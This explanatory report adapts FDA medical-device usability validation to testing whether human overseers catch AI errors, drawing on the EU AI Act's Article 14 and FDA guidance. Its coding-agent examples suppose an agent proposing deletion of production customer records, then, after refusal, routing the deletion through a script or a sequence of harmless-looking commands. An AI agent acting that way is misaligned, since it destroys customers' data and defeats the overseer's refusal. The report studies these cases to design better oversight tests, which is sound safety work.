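# Testing Whether Human Overseers Catch AI Errors, Using Medical Device Usability Methods

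## Usability validation of medical devices and the question of human oversight

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means assigning a person, the overseer, to check what an AI system produces or does and to correct, reject or stop it when it is wrong. The overseer might be a radiologist who reads a brain scan after software has marked a suspected bleed, or an engineer who approves commands from an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks largely on its own) before they run. Many organisations consider an AI system safe enough to use because it has an overseer, but few have measured whether the overseer notices its errors.

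Makers of medical devices face a similar question. An infusion pump, which feeds drugs or fluids into a patient's vein, can work as designed and still injure the patient if a nurse misreads the screen. Makers therefore test the person and the machine together. They watch people like the eventual users perform tasks where mistakes could cause harm, then change the design to address what goes wrong. The main American account of this method is *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. The guidance is not binding, and makers may use another approach that satisfies the law. "Human factors engineering" and "usability engineering" both mean using knowledge of human behaviour, abilities and limits to design equipment.

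### How device makers test for use errors

A use error is something a user does or fails to do that differs from what the maker expected and that did or could lead to harm. FDA adds that the result must also differ from what the user expected and must not be caused solely by device failure. An overseer's approval of a wrong output can therefore count as a use error. The AI error, meaning an output or action that is wrong or harmful by a standard fixed before the test, is a system failure, but the overseer was there to catch it and did not. FDA allows for hazards that arise from use and device failure together.

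A critical task is a user task that could cause serious harm if done incorrectly or not at all, where harm includes compromised medical care. Risk standards normally combine severity with probability, but FDA uses severity alone to decide which tasks are critical. It considers the probability of a use error very difficult to determine, and notes that many use errors are discovered only by watching people use the device.

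The method covers bad habits that the maker could have foreseen, but not sabotage or recklessness that no reasonable design could prevent, which FDA calls abnormal use. An overseer who has approved two hundred correct outputs in a row and stops reading the next ones closely has fallen into a foreseeable habit, so by FDA's reasoning it is the designer's problem to deal with.

The process starts with a description of the users, their workplaces and the device's interface. Users differ in eyesight, dexterity, memory, training and willingness to learn. Rooms may be dark, noisy or full of similar equipment. The interface covers everything the user sees, hears or touches, including labels, instructions and training.

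The next step is the use-related risk analysis, a table that links each user task to its possible use errors, the harm they could cause, the severity of that harm and the measures against it. To build the table, analysts break use of the device into small steps. In FDA's example, a hand-held blood glucose meter, the user inserts a test strip, lances a finger, applies the blood, waits for a result, reads it, interprets it and decides what to do. For each step, the analysts ask which errors a user might make, what circumstances might cause them, what harm could follow and what change could prevent it. The last three steps are mental and resemble an overseer's work more closely than handling the strip does.

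Analysts can work upwards from single user actions to the failures they might cause (failure mode effects analysis) or downwards from a feared outcome to the actions that could produce it (fault tree analysis). They also search complaint files and incident databases for problems with similar devices. FDA does not accept this desk work on its own, because it involves no real users and use errors often surprise the analysts. Andrea Fiala, an FDA engineer, called the table a living document at a July 2026 public briefing, transcribed in FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026). The maker should keep adding risks to it as they are found during design.

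While the design can still change, the maker runs formative evaluations, which are tests meant to find weaknesses and can be quite informal. In a cognitive walk-through, a facilitator guides a participant through using the device and asks them to describe their thoughts as they go. In simulated-use testing, participants work more independently, perhaps on a manikin or with the power off. Company employees may take part, although FDA warns that unusually careful or well-trained participants can make a poor design look sound. A maker who skips this stage is more likely to discover design flaws in the final test, which then in effect becomes a formative evaluation, and the maker has to run another final test.

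The maker then changes the design to remove the hazards it found. FDA ranks the possible fixes in an order taken from ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices. The best fix is a design that makes the error impossible, such as a connector that fits only the correct port. Protective measures such as interlocks and alerts come next. Warnings, instructions and training come last, because they depend on the user remembering them or looking them up at the right moment.

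The final stage is the validation test, which some practitioners call summative usability testing. FDA sets four conditions for it:

- The participants represent the people who will actually use the device.
- They perform all the critical tasks.
- The interface is the final design.
- The test conditions are realistic enough to represent actual use.

Much of FDA's detailed advice follows from these conditions. Thinking aloud is useful in formative work but unsuitable for a validation test, because people do not use devices that way. The maker's employees may not take part unless all the real users are employees. Participants receive the same training as real users, then wait between a lunch break and several days before the test, because people forget some of what they are taught. The maker defines successful performance of each task before the test begins. FDA recommends at least 15 participants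 from each distinct group of users.

Observers record use errors and close calls, in which a user makes an error or has a difficulty that could cause harm but recovers in time. Some critical tasks depend on knowledge that can't be observed, such as knowing that a device must never operate in oxygen-rich air, so the facilitator asks open questions about them. Participants then explain in an interview what happened from their perspective. FDA does not accept the interview as a substitute for observation, because a participant can make several errors, notice none of them and have no complaints. Asking AI overseers whether they feel able to spot mistakes would have the same problem.

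### The infusion-line case

FDA illustrates the analysis with a hypothetical test of a device that delivers fluid through an infusion line. Users sometimes have to purge the line by running fluid through it, and they must disconnect it from the patient first. Three participants started the purge with the line still connected. The observers saw the errors but could not tell why they happened.

In the interviews, all three participants said they had made the error because the purge options on the screen confused them. Two others, who had made no error, mentioned the same confusion, and all five suggested ways to make the screen clearer. The maker redesigned the screen and ran the test again. This time nobody made an error on the task or reported difficulty with it, and no new problems appeared.

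FDA invented this case for teaching, so the clean retest is not evidence that redesigns usually succeed. The case does show why the method combines observing participants with asking them questions. Observation alone would have shown that three participants failed but not why, and it would have missed the two who got the task right despite the screen. The case also shows that FDA looks for a remedy in the design, since the fix was a redesign rather than retraining the three participants or telling them to be more careful.

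In another of FDA's hypothetical results, which is closer to the overseer's situation, a user ignored a device's overheating warning because the device had raised repeated false alarms. FDA suggests reducing the false alarms, emphasising the warning in the manual and covering the problem in training. People who review an AI system's alerts can learn to disbelieve them in the same way.

### The 2026 revision and the international standard

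On 3 August 2026, FDA revised its guidance for the first time since 2016, and *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026) is now the final version. The core expectations have not changed. *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026), from Emergo by UL, a consultancy for device makers, describes the revision as a clarification that leaves unchanged the expectations for critical tasks, design-based risk reduction and validation with representative users. Research Collective, another human factors consultancy, also calls it an update rather than a rewrite. Both firms sell advice on the subject and would have had reason to announce a larger change.

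Most of the revision concerns terminology. Research Collective reports that FDA added definitions of several terms, including harm, serious harm, residual risk, use environment and use-related risk analysis. A task is now defined as one or more interactions with a device to achieve a desired result; the 2016 text defined it as an action or set of actions with a goal. The definition of formative evaluation is now shorter and mentions unanticipated use errors. FDA also deleted the appendix that outlined a report to the agency, and now refers manufacturers to a separate May 2026 guidance on what to submit.

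An example from the July briefing on that separate guidance shows where device practice may fall short for AI. A company improves the algorithm in its software for detecting gastrointestinal lesions but leaves the screen, users and labelling as they were. FDA asks for only a conclusion and a short summary of the human factors work, because the user's interaction with the software hasn't changed. However, the new algorithm can miss different lesions from the old one, so a doctor who had learned where the old version was weak may now look in the wrong places. Fiala stressed that FDA's submission categories determine only what a company sends to the agency, not how much testing it should do.

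Outside the United States, makers more often work from IEC 62366-1, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard on usability engineering for medical devices. *Medical devices*, from iTeh Standards, outlines a process similar to FDA's. The maker identifies the interface features that bear on safety, the likely use errors and the foreseeable hazards, then describes "hazard-related use scenarios" and selects some of them for the summative evaluation, which is the final test. Design work and formative evaluations come before that test, and the maker keeps a file as evidence of the process. According to the Johner Institute, a consultancy on device regulation, hazard-related use scenarios largely correspond to FDA's critical tasks. FDA listed IEC 62366 among the standards it recognised in 2016, and it drew on IEC 62366-1 for its revised definitions of 2026. The two approaches still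 differ in some details, and FDA cautioned in 2016 that some definitions of summative testing leave out parts of validation that it considers essential.

### Human oversight and Article 14

Researchers do not yet agree on what human oversight of AI is. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a working definition of it as a deliberate human activity intended to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law requires it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe.

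Human oversight can take three forms, each more demanding than the last. In a handover, the human takes control when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. In error detection, the human identifies bad outputs and decides whether to override them. In what Gaube and colleagues call synergy, the human overrides wrong outputs and leaves right ones alone, well enough that the human and system together do better than either would alone. Error detection is the easiest to turn into a usability test, since a tester can show an overseer a wrong output and observe the response. But because synergy also requires leaving right outputs alone, the test should also count how often the overseer rejects them. Otherwise, an overseer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

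Gaube and colleagues also list ways oversight fails: overseers miss errors, notice them but intervene badly, or introduce errors and biases of their own. Poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which a person is responsible for preventing harm but lacks the means to do so.

In the European Union, human oversight is also a legal requirement. Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, applies to "high-risk" systems, which include certain uses in hiring, education, credit scoring and medicine. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, these systems must be designed so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the Act's other requirements have been applied. The provider,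 the company that develops the system or has it developed, must build in some oversight measures, and the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must carry out others.

The Article also requires the provider to enable overseers to understand the system's capacities and limitations, monitor its operation and interpret its output correctly. Overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

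This list does not set a proportion of errors that overseers must catch, or prescribe a test to measure how many they do catch. The word "effectively" implies some standard of performance, but most of the text concerns what the overseer knows and which controls are available. A stop button satisfies part of the Article even if no one would press it in time. Device engineers rank warnings and training below any change to the design, so by their standards awareness of automation bias is a rather weak safeguard.

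The obligations do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them, the National Law Review reports. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, they will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment, education, migration and biometrics, from 2 December 2027. They will apply to systems embedded in products already covered by EU safety legislation, including medical devices, from 2 August 2028. The annotated text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives the same dates.

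### Checklists and empirical tests

When the requirements take effect, somebody will have to decide whether a company's oversight complies. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes possible methods ranging from checklists to empirical tests.

A checklist turns Article 14 into items an auditor can tick, such as whether someone has told the overseer about the tendency to overtrust AI outputs, whether the overseer has had adequate training on the system's limits, and whether there is a stop button. The case for this approach is mostly practical. Auditors already work this way in other fields, it costs little, and companies know what they have to do. That clarity matters most to small businesses without a compliance department, some of which may avoid AI altogether if they cannot tell whether they comply.

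A company can satisfy every item on the checklist while its overseers miss most of the errors. The list also has no natural end. Langer and colleagues point out that one could add items on overseers' skills, shift length and much else, at any level of detail, and that it is unclear how often an auditor should repeat the check.

In an empirical test, overseers monitor the system for a set time while researchers record whether they detect the bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override the system accurately. A company could also test several designs, such as different ways of explaining the system's outputs, and keep the one that helps overseers most. Only empirical testing produces evidence that oversight works, and it can also show how to improve oversight.

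Testing overseers is also expensive. A company needs people who know how to run user studies, and a reliable conclusion may require several studies. Results from one setting may not transfer to another, since watching an autonomous vehicle takes sustained vigilance, while reviewing credit decisions may take training in ethical reasoning. Nobody has settled whether a software update or a change of staff should trigger a new test. Langer and colleagues suggest that an auditor start with the checklist and call for a test where the checklist is inconclusive.

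That order seems doubtful, because a checklist can give a clear answer to the wrong question, and then nobody would call for the test. Device regulation has a better rule. If participants make use errors on critical tasks in a validation test, FDA does not accept a promise of more training or revised instructions as a fix unless the maker supplies data showing that it works. A ticked box for automation-bias training is much the same kind of evidence as that promise, since it shows that someone applied a measure but not whether the measure had any effect. A checklist could still be used to confirm things like the existence of the stop button, with a test for the overseer's critical tasks.

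Device practice also weakens the objection about cost. FDA's method uses simulated conditions and modest numbers of participants, and after a redesign the maker may limit the new test to the parts of use that the change affects. Two of the objections still hold. First, a device maker usually knows the correct action, and nobody disputes, for example, that purging a connected line is wrong. An AI tester may not know which outputs the overseer should have rejected, because, as Langer and colleagues note, fairness has several definitions that no system can satisfy all at once. The method works only where somebody can define beforehand what counts as an AI error. Second, a pump maker controls the whole interface and can describe its users fairly well, while an AI provider may sell one system to many deployers, each with its own staff, workload and rules.

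The method has had little testing in AI oversight so far, and AI companies do not appear to have published validation tests of their own human reviewers. But Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, virtually any arrangement could count as compliant, and a company could defend whatever it had done as the best possible option.

### The European standard on human oversight

A European standard is supposed to fill part of this gap, but its numbering has changed, so older descriptions are misleading. The draft EN 18229-1 originally covered "Logging, transparency and human oversight". That title appears in ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025), a catalogue entry from Serbia's standards institute. VDE's *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in February by a German engineering association, still describes the draft that way. By May 2026 the committee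 had split the document. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the European standards body's draft of Part 1, covers only logging, and human oversight has moved to EN 18229-3.

Part 3 is still a draft. The German edition, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), appeared on 7 August 2026 and was open for public comment until 7 October. According to the scope statement in BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, the draft is meant mainly for organisations in any sector that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. DIN's table of contents lists separate clauses for reviewing outputs afterwards, intervening after an alert and monitoring continuously. It also lists a clause headed "Testing for automation bias", so the draft covers testing as well as awareness. That clause takes up less than a page, whereas FDA's 2016 guidance devotes about nine pages to the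 validation test, excluding appendices.

AI medical devices already fall under both the EU's device regulations and its AI Act. The European Commission's official guidance, *MDCG 2025-6* (2025), explains how the two fit together, and the law firm Hogan Lovells reports that both require makers to document their usability engineering. A company that sells scan-reading software may therefore already be testing whether doctors can use its interface. To learn whether doctors also catch the software's mistakes, the company would have to include scans that the software has read wrongly in its tests.

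## Defining the overseer's critical tasks

Before a company can test whether doctors catch its software's mistakes, it has to decide which mistakes they should catch and what they should do about them. The assurance that "a human reviews every output" specifies neither. It would be true even if a doctor opened each report and signed it unread, so no test could prove it false.

### The oversight claim

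An oversight claim restates that assurance in a form a test could refute. It specifies the overseer, the AI system, the kinds of AI error, the information on the overseer's screen, the time available and the action that prevents the harm.

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to draft discharge summaries, the letters that tell a patient's family doctor and pharmacist what happened in hospital and which drugs to continue. An elderly woman is going home on 2.5 mg of oral morphine every four hours, but the model's draft lists 25 mg, a dose that could stop her breathing. The hospital might claim that the ward physician who signs the summary will notice any dose that differs dangerously from the medication chart and correct it before the summary leaves the hospital. The claim would assume that the physician sees the draft and chart side by side on the screen and has about three minutes per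 summary.

Suppose a software company lets a coding agent, an AI agent that writes and runs software, tidy its databases only if an engineer approves each command. When asked to clear out old test data, the agent proposes a command that would delete customer records from the production database, the live one that customers depend on. The claim here might be that the engineer on duty will recognise any command that would destroy production data without authorisation. The engineer handles about forty requests an hour. They see the text of the command, the name of the database and the agent's stated reason, and must refuse the command before it runs.

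Naming the overseer can be hard because several people may share the job. Gaube and colleagues describe a tool that checks head scans for bleeding. They count the radiologists who read the marked scans as users of the tool, and assign oversight to a senior radiologist who audits the diagnoses and to safety officers who watch for a decline in the model's performance. An auditor who reviews last month's diagnoses can prevent future harm but is too late to help the patients already diagnosed. Both claims above concern what Gaube and colleagues call real-time oversight, in which someone can still stop or change a single output before it does damage.

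The time available can decide the result. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI system's marking of student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or just under 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. If a university says only that experts check the marks, readers can't tell whether the experts have fifteen seconds or fifteen minutes per answer. When the participants discussed what they needed, a clear understanding of their role, responsibilities and tasks was among the main requirements. This suggests that overseers would also benefit from a written claim.

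Faas and colleagues also draw on Sterz and colleagues, who argue that an overseer is effective only if four conditions hold. The overseer must have the means to intervene ("causal power"), enough knowledge to recognise the risk ("epistemic access"), control over their own behaviour, which fatigue or drink can remove, and the motivation to do the job well. An oversight claim directly addresses the means and the knowledge because it specifies the action, the information and the time. Fatigue and motivation depend on the person and the shift, so the test has to reproduce them.

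Writing the claim down can expose a fault before anyone runs a test. If the physician's screen shows the draft without the medication chart, she can check the 25 mg dose only against her general sense of what patients take. Similarly, the engineer may not be able to tell a harmless deletion from a disastrous one if the approval request doesn't name the database.

### Six steps from noticing to confirming

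Catching an AI error takes several steps, and an overseer can fail at any of them. The steps follow the model of device use in FDA's 2016 guidance, in which a user perceives information from the device, interprets it, decides what to do and operates a control. The device then responds, and the user considers the response and may repeat the steps.

| Step | Type of process | Physician and the tenfold dose | Engineer and the deletion |
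|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Perception | Reads the morphine line | Reads the command and the name of the database |
| Understand | Cognition | Grasps that the patient would take 25 mg every four hours | Works out which records the command would delete |
| Judge | Cognition | Compares the dose with the chart and concludes that it is wrong | Compares the command with the assignment and concludes that it goes too far |
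| Decide | Cognition | Chooses to correct the dose before signing | Chooses to refuse, not to approve now and check later |
| Intervene | Action | Changes 25 mg to 2.5 mg | Refuses the command before it runs |
| Confirm that the intervention worked | Perception and cognition | Checks that the version sent out says 2.5 mg | Checks that the agent has not deleted the records another way |

FDA recommends that analysts check every task for failures of perception, cognition and action. Perception can fail because information is hard to see or easy to overlook. Cognition can fail because the user misunderstands the information or finds that it conflicts with past experience. An action can be wrong, badly timed or impossible.

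The division matters because overseers can miss the same error in different ways. One physician never reads the morphine line, while another reads and understands it but assumes that a colleague has raised the dose. Both sign the dangerous summary, but larger type would help only the first. Noticing, understanding and judging leave little trace on the screen, so a tester needs the follow-up interview to find out where an overseer went wrong.

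An analysis that stops at the intervention can miss cases where the overseer catches the error but the harm still follows. The physician might correct the dose in the text of the letter but leave the wrong figure in a table lower down, from which the pharmacist will dispense. The agent might respond to the refusal by putting the same deletion into a script.

An overseer's mistake can also come well before the AI error. *Medical Device Use-Safety* (Kaye and Crowley, 2000), the FDA guidance that the 2016 document replaced, describes a patient who calibrates a home-testing device incorrectly, does everything else properly, and makes a health decision based on a false reading. An engineer who begins the day by giving the agent standing permission to run commands on the production database makes a similar mistake. The dangerous command will never appear for approval, however closely the engineer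 reads the others. The analysis therefore has to include setting up the system as well as reviewing its outputs.

### Why severity decides

FDA came gradually to its rule that severity alone decides which tasks are critical. In 2000, Kaye and Crowley told makers to estimate the risk of each hazard from its likelihood and severity, but warned that such estimates could mislead. Makers cannot estimate the likelihood of a hazard they have not thought of. Their studies will probably produce fewer use errors than real life does. And users often handle rare situations badly, because designers, trainers and manual writers have not prepared them. By 2016 FDA had settled on severity alone. Strochlic and Wiklund, who write on human factors at the safety-testing company UL, likewise advise against dismissing a use error just because it is highly unlikely.

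For AI oversight, the point about rare situations is the most important. The number of harmful outputs that get past an overseer is roughly:

number of outputs × share with an AI error × miss rate

In a hypothetical example, a model writes 100,000 discharge summaries, one in 1,000 contains a dangerous dose, and physicians miss a fifth of those, so 20 dangerous summaries go out. If a better model made a tenth as many errors and the physicians stayed as watchful, only two would go out. But if the physicians saw errors so rarely that they began to skim and missed half of them, five would go out. The example shows why the model's error rate and the physicians' miss rate are not independent. A hospital that stopped testing dose checks because its model had become reliable would be stopping when its physicians had the least practice at catching errors.

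One of FDA's reasons, that error rates are hard to estimate, is weaker for AI than for pumps. A hospital can measure how often its model gets doses wrong by comparing a few thousand drafts with the records, whereas a pump maker has no similar way to estimate how often nurses will make mistakes. But the measured rate applies only to one version of the model and the patients it has seen so far. It can help the hospital decide which fault in the model to fix first, but a low rate is a poor reason to leave a task out of the test.

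Choosing critical tasks by severity alone could include too many. An error in almost any line of a discharge summary could injure somebody, whether the line covers allergies, the diagnosis or pending test results. Kaye and Crowley advise keeping the set of scenarios manageable without dismissing unusual ones that could have serious consequences. Counting tasks instead of lines helps, because "Check each dose against the chart" is one critical task whether the patient takes two drugs or twelve.

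FDA has kept a similar emphasis in its early thinking about generative AI. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper, which it says is neither draft nor final guidance, and described it on the web page *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The law firm Covington's summary, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), explains that FDA proposes to rate risk by what the software does, from providing information to acting on its own, and by what follows if somebody relies on an incorrect output. The rating would not include how often outputs are incorrect. FDA has not yet matched levels of risk to particular kinds of testing.

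Outside medicine, an organisation must also decide what "serious" means. The 2016 definition of a critical task covers serious harm to a patient or user, but deleted customer records may injure nobody. FDA's 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, follows ISO 14971 in also counting damage to property or the environment as harm. The software company could reasonably treat any permanent loss of customer records as serious, provided it says so before the test.

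### Risk tables for the two examples

FDA suggests that a team including a device user, a design engineer and a human factors specialist build the use-related risk analysis. For the coding agent, the team might consist of an engineer who approves commands every day, a database administrator and someone who has studied how the agent fails. A team can start from a harm, such as the patient taking ten times her dose, and ask what could cause it, or from an error, such as the physician skimming the drug list, and ask what it could lead to.

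These rows are for the discharge summary:

| Overseer's task | What the model did | Possible use error | Harm and severity | Measure against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice each dose | Wrote 25 mg of morphine for 2.5 mg | Skims the drug list and does not read the line | Patient may stop breathing: serious | Ordinary software compares draft with chart and puts mismatches at the top |
| Judge each dose against the chart | Same error | Reads 25 mg but assumes that a colleague raised the dose | Patient may stop breathing: serious | Screen shows the charted dose, its date and the prescriber beside the drafted one |
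| Correct a wrong dose | Wrote the wrong dose in both the letter and the drug table | Corrects the letter but not the table | Pharmacist dispenses from the table: serious | One field supplies the dose to both places |
| Confirm the correction | Same error | Sends an earlier version without noticing | Patient may stop breathing: serious | System deletes earlier versions and shows the final doses before sending |
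| Accept an unusual but correct dose | Correctly gave a high dose to a patient long used to morphine | "Corrects" it to a usual starting dose | Severe pain and withdrawal: serious | Screen shows the patient's dose history |
| Check the clinic's room number | Wrote the wrong room | Does not notice | Patient arrives a few minutes late: minor | Usual proofreading; not a critical task |

And these are for the coding agent:

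| Overseer's task | What the agent did | Possible use error | Harm and severity | Measure against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the agent's permissions | Nothing yet | Gives standing approval for commands on the production database | A later deletion runs unseen: serious | The agent's account has no right to delete production data |
| Notice the target of a command | Aimed the deletion at production instead of the test copy | Reads only the stated reason, "clear old test data", and approves | Permanent loss of customer records: serious | Request opens with the database name and the number of records at stake |
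| Understand what a command would delete | Left out the condition that limits the deletion to test records | Takes the command to be limited and approves | Permanent loss of customer records: serious | A trial run lists the affected records without deleting them |
| Refuse a dangerous command | Proposed either of these deletions | Recognises the danger but presses "approve" from habit | Permanent loss of customer records: serious | Deletions require the engineer to type the name of the database |
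| Confirm that the refusal held | Put the refused deletion into a script | Approves the script without opening it | Permanent loss of customer records: serious | System flags later commands that touch the same records |
| Approve a safe deletion | Correctly proposed to remove expired test data | Refuses it | Work stops for a few minutes: minor | Trial run shows that only test records are affected |

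The tables have no column for probability. They do include correct outputs, since rejecting one can be as dangerous as accepting a wrong one. The physician who lowers the high morphine dose when it is correct injures the patient. In the engineer's case, a false rejection usually only wastes time, though rejecting an urgent security fix would be more serious.

Some of the measures would remove the overseer's task. If the agent's account cannot delete production data, nobody has to catch a command to delete it. FDA's order of preference puts that kind of fix first. A company that builds such a table may find that it was relying on a person where a restriction would have worked better.

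Other measures bring risks of their own, which Kaye and Crowley tell makers to check for. Physicians who get used to a list of mismatched doses may stop reading the rest of the summary. If the comparison software cannot detect that the model has left out a drug, the list could make that omission harder to catch. The team would then add a row for the missing drug, and the test would need to include such an omission.

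### When the system and the overseer both fail

FDA's definition of use error excludes results caused solely by device failure, which is a problem for all these rows. When the physician signs for 25 mg of morphine, for example, the wrong dose came from the model, so someone could argue that the device failed and that the physician's miss does not belong in a usability test.

The team that tests the model may accept some wrong doses, expecting a physician to catch them, while the team that tests usability leaves wrong doses out of its tests because they are faults in the model. Then nobody measures whether the physician catches them, although the safety case depends on the physician doing so.

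FDA's overlap category, for hazards that arise from use and device failure together, can include such cases. Kaye and Crowley had already listed failure to recognise and act on information from monitoring devices among the hazards of use. That is close to the overseer's task, except that the physician has to distrust the system's output, whereas a nurse who ignores a heart monitor is ignoring a correct reading.

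The category works well enough in ordinary cases. If the agent deletes the records without requesting approval, the engineer played no part, so the result is only a device failure. If the physician lowers a correct dose, the model worked, so the result is only a use error. If she signs a wrong dose that she could have compared with the chart, both she and the model contributed. The device failure did not solely cause that result, so the case is both a device failure and a use error.

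An error that nobody could have caught is harder to classify. Suppose the screen shows only the draft, the chart is in another system that the physician cannot open, and the wrong dose is within the usual range. If the error were blamed on the model alone because her signature changed nothing, a company could reduce its count of use errors, even to zero, by showing its overseers less.

The oversight claim can resolve this problem because FDA judges a use error against what the maker expected, and the claim states that expectation. If the hospital claims that the physician will catch dangerous doses, any dangerous dose she signs counts as a miss, whatever the reason. The missing chart is then an interface fault that caused the miss, like the confusing purge screen in FDA's infusion-line case. If the hospital believes that no physician could catch such a dose, it should exclude that kind of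 error from the claim and guard against it another way.

A missed AI error can therefore count as a use error under FDA's category, but the category does not establish how to divide the blame or provide a measurement. For that, the hospital needs two studies, because neither can replace the other. An evaluation of the model measures how often it writes a dangerous dose. The validation test then gives physicians drafts that contain such doses and measures how often they miss them.

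### FDA's draft guidance on AI-enabled devices

FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 addresses the problem of wrong outputs more directly than the general human factors guidance, but it does not set out a test for them. It was still a draft in October 2026. FDA had put the final version on its lower-priority list for fiscal 2026. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that on 1 October FDA made finishing the guidance a top priority for the following twelve months, along with drafting advice on generative AI.

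In the draft, FDA asks makers to consider the risks of information that users misunderstand, misuse or never receive. For example, a user may not know that a model performs worse on one subtype of a disease, or may be unable to tell that the device is not working properly. According to the appendix on usability, AI makes this worse because users may have no easy, independent way to check whether a recommendation is appropriate. A doctor can follow a simple decision tree from start to finish, but nobody may be able to explain a large neural network well enough for a user to fully understand the basis for its recommendation. FDA expects more trouble when users have little training in interpreting models or must act urgently, when no evident biological mechanism underlies the output, and when updates change the model.

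If a device has a critical task, FDA refers the maker to the usual validation test. The appendix is mainly for devices that do not require a report on that test, and it gives makers more freedom in how they evaluate usability. The evaluation should show that users can both find the information and apply it in real clinical decisions. For a complex device, the maker could make the evaluation part of a small clinical study that records how users interpreted the outputs and what they did next. FDA also warns that makers may have to address any risk from misinterpretation, not only the risk of serious harm. An AI provider might therefore keep the minor rows in its table and address their risks, but reserve the full validation test for the critical rows.

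In *FDA's Human Factors Expectations for AI-enabled Software Functions*, Henry and Forton (2026), human factors specialists at the consultancy Emergo by UL, read the draft as a broader change. They advise makers to analyse over-reliance and under-reliance on AI, as well as automation bias. For a tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, they would test whether clinicians understand what triggered an alert and what confidence level the system assigned to it. They also say a test should show whether users recognise when to override or question an output. In some cases, they say, the maker might need to compare people using the AI with people using a similar device without it.

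The overseer's central task is to override wrong outputs, but FDA's usability appendix does not call for testing participants with wrong outputs. Most of the appendix concerns whether users understand the device's output. A physician can understand "25 mg every four hours" and still not realise that the dose is wrong. In the six-step model, a study of interpretation might show that she noticed and understood the dose, but it would not show whether she judged it correctly unless some of the doses were wrong.

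### Errors that nobody can list in advance

One objection is that no table could list all the errors of a general-purpose language model or an agent. A pump has few enough buttons that a team with patience can work through them all, but a language model can produce almost any text, and an agent with access to a command line can do almost anything the computer allows. On this view, a test based on such a table would cover only the errors that somebody had thought of.

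Part of the reply is that the table covers a particular use of the model. Covington reports that FDA takes this view of medical products built on other companies' models, requiring the manufacturer to evaluate the finished device, not the underlying model. A discharge summary has a limited set of contents, and most of its dangerous errors fall into a few classes: wrong values, omissions, invented facts, and results that belong to another patient. The tenfold dose then represents the class of wrong values, which also includes wrong units and wrong frequencies. A coding agent may act on the wrong target, affect more than it should, reveal a secret, or work around a refusal.

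Like device makers, teams can find these classes in complaints and incident reports. FDA adds that training and sales staff often know about problems with use. Teams may also find others by watching overseers at their normal work. AI systems also leave more detailed logs than most older devices could. A hospital can compare each draft with the version the physician signed and study every change. However, this comparison reveals only the errors that someone caught and some correct entries that someone made wrong. To find the missed errors, a second physician has to check a sample of signed summaries against the patients' records.

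Grouping errors solves only part of the problem, because two errors in the same class may not be equally easy to catch. A physician who spots 25 mg in place of 2.5 mg may overlook 5 mg, which looks like an ordinary dose. Omissions are even harder to catch, since a missing allergy leaves nothing on the page to notice. It therefore makes sense to divide the classes by what the overseer would have to notice rather than by what went wrong inside the model. For agents, one class of error involves no single wrong output. An agent might use one command to copy only some of the records to a new table, a second to redirect the application to that table, and a third to delete the original table. Each command could look reasonable by itself. The overseer has to follow the whole sequence to catch the error, so this task needs its own row.

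The classes can also change after the test. If a company builds on another firm's model, an update to that model may remove old errors and introduce new ones. In its discussion paper, FDA asks how makers could detect and respond to such updates, and whether agents need additional evaluation and oversight, but does not propose answers.

Device makers do not claim to have a complete list either. FDA accepts that some use errors will appear only in the validation test, so it wants the test to be able to detect errors nobody predicted. For an AI system, that means recording every output the overseer accepts or rejects, including those the testers believed to be correct, and investigating any decision the testers did not expect. Any new kind of dangerous error found this way is added to the table, and the oversight claim should not cover it until the company has tested overseers on it.

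## Choosing overseers, working conditions and planted errors

A risk table lists the errors that overseers must catch, but the result of a test also depends on who takes part, how hurried and tired they are, and how often the errors appear. A physician who reviews six wrong doses in a quiet hour, knowing that someone is watching, will probably catch more of them than she would on a busy ward.

### Who takes part

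FDA treats two groups of users as distinct if they differ in ways that would probably affect how they interact with the device, or if they do different tasks with it. Children and adults are distinct groups, as are professionals and lay people. FDA advises makers to focus on differences that could affect use of the particular interface, such as age, education, impaired senses or occupational specialty. Each distinct group needs its own set of participants.

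Knowledge is probably the most important difference between overseers, because it determines which errors they can recognise. A newly qualified doctor and a consultant may check discharge summaries on the same screen, but the consultant has seen far more morphine prescriptions and may find a dose odd before looking at the chart. If both sign summaries, the hospital should test them as two groups. But engineers on the day and night shifts may have the same knowledge and duties. The company can then test them as one group, running some sessions at night to cover both sets of working conditions.

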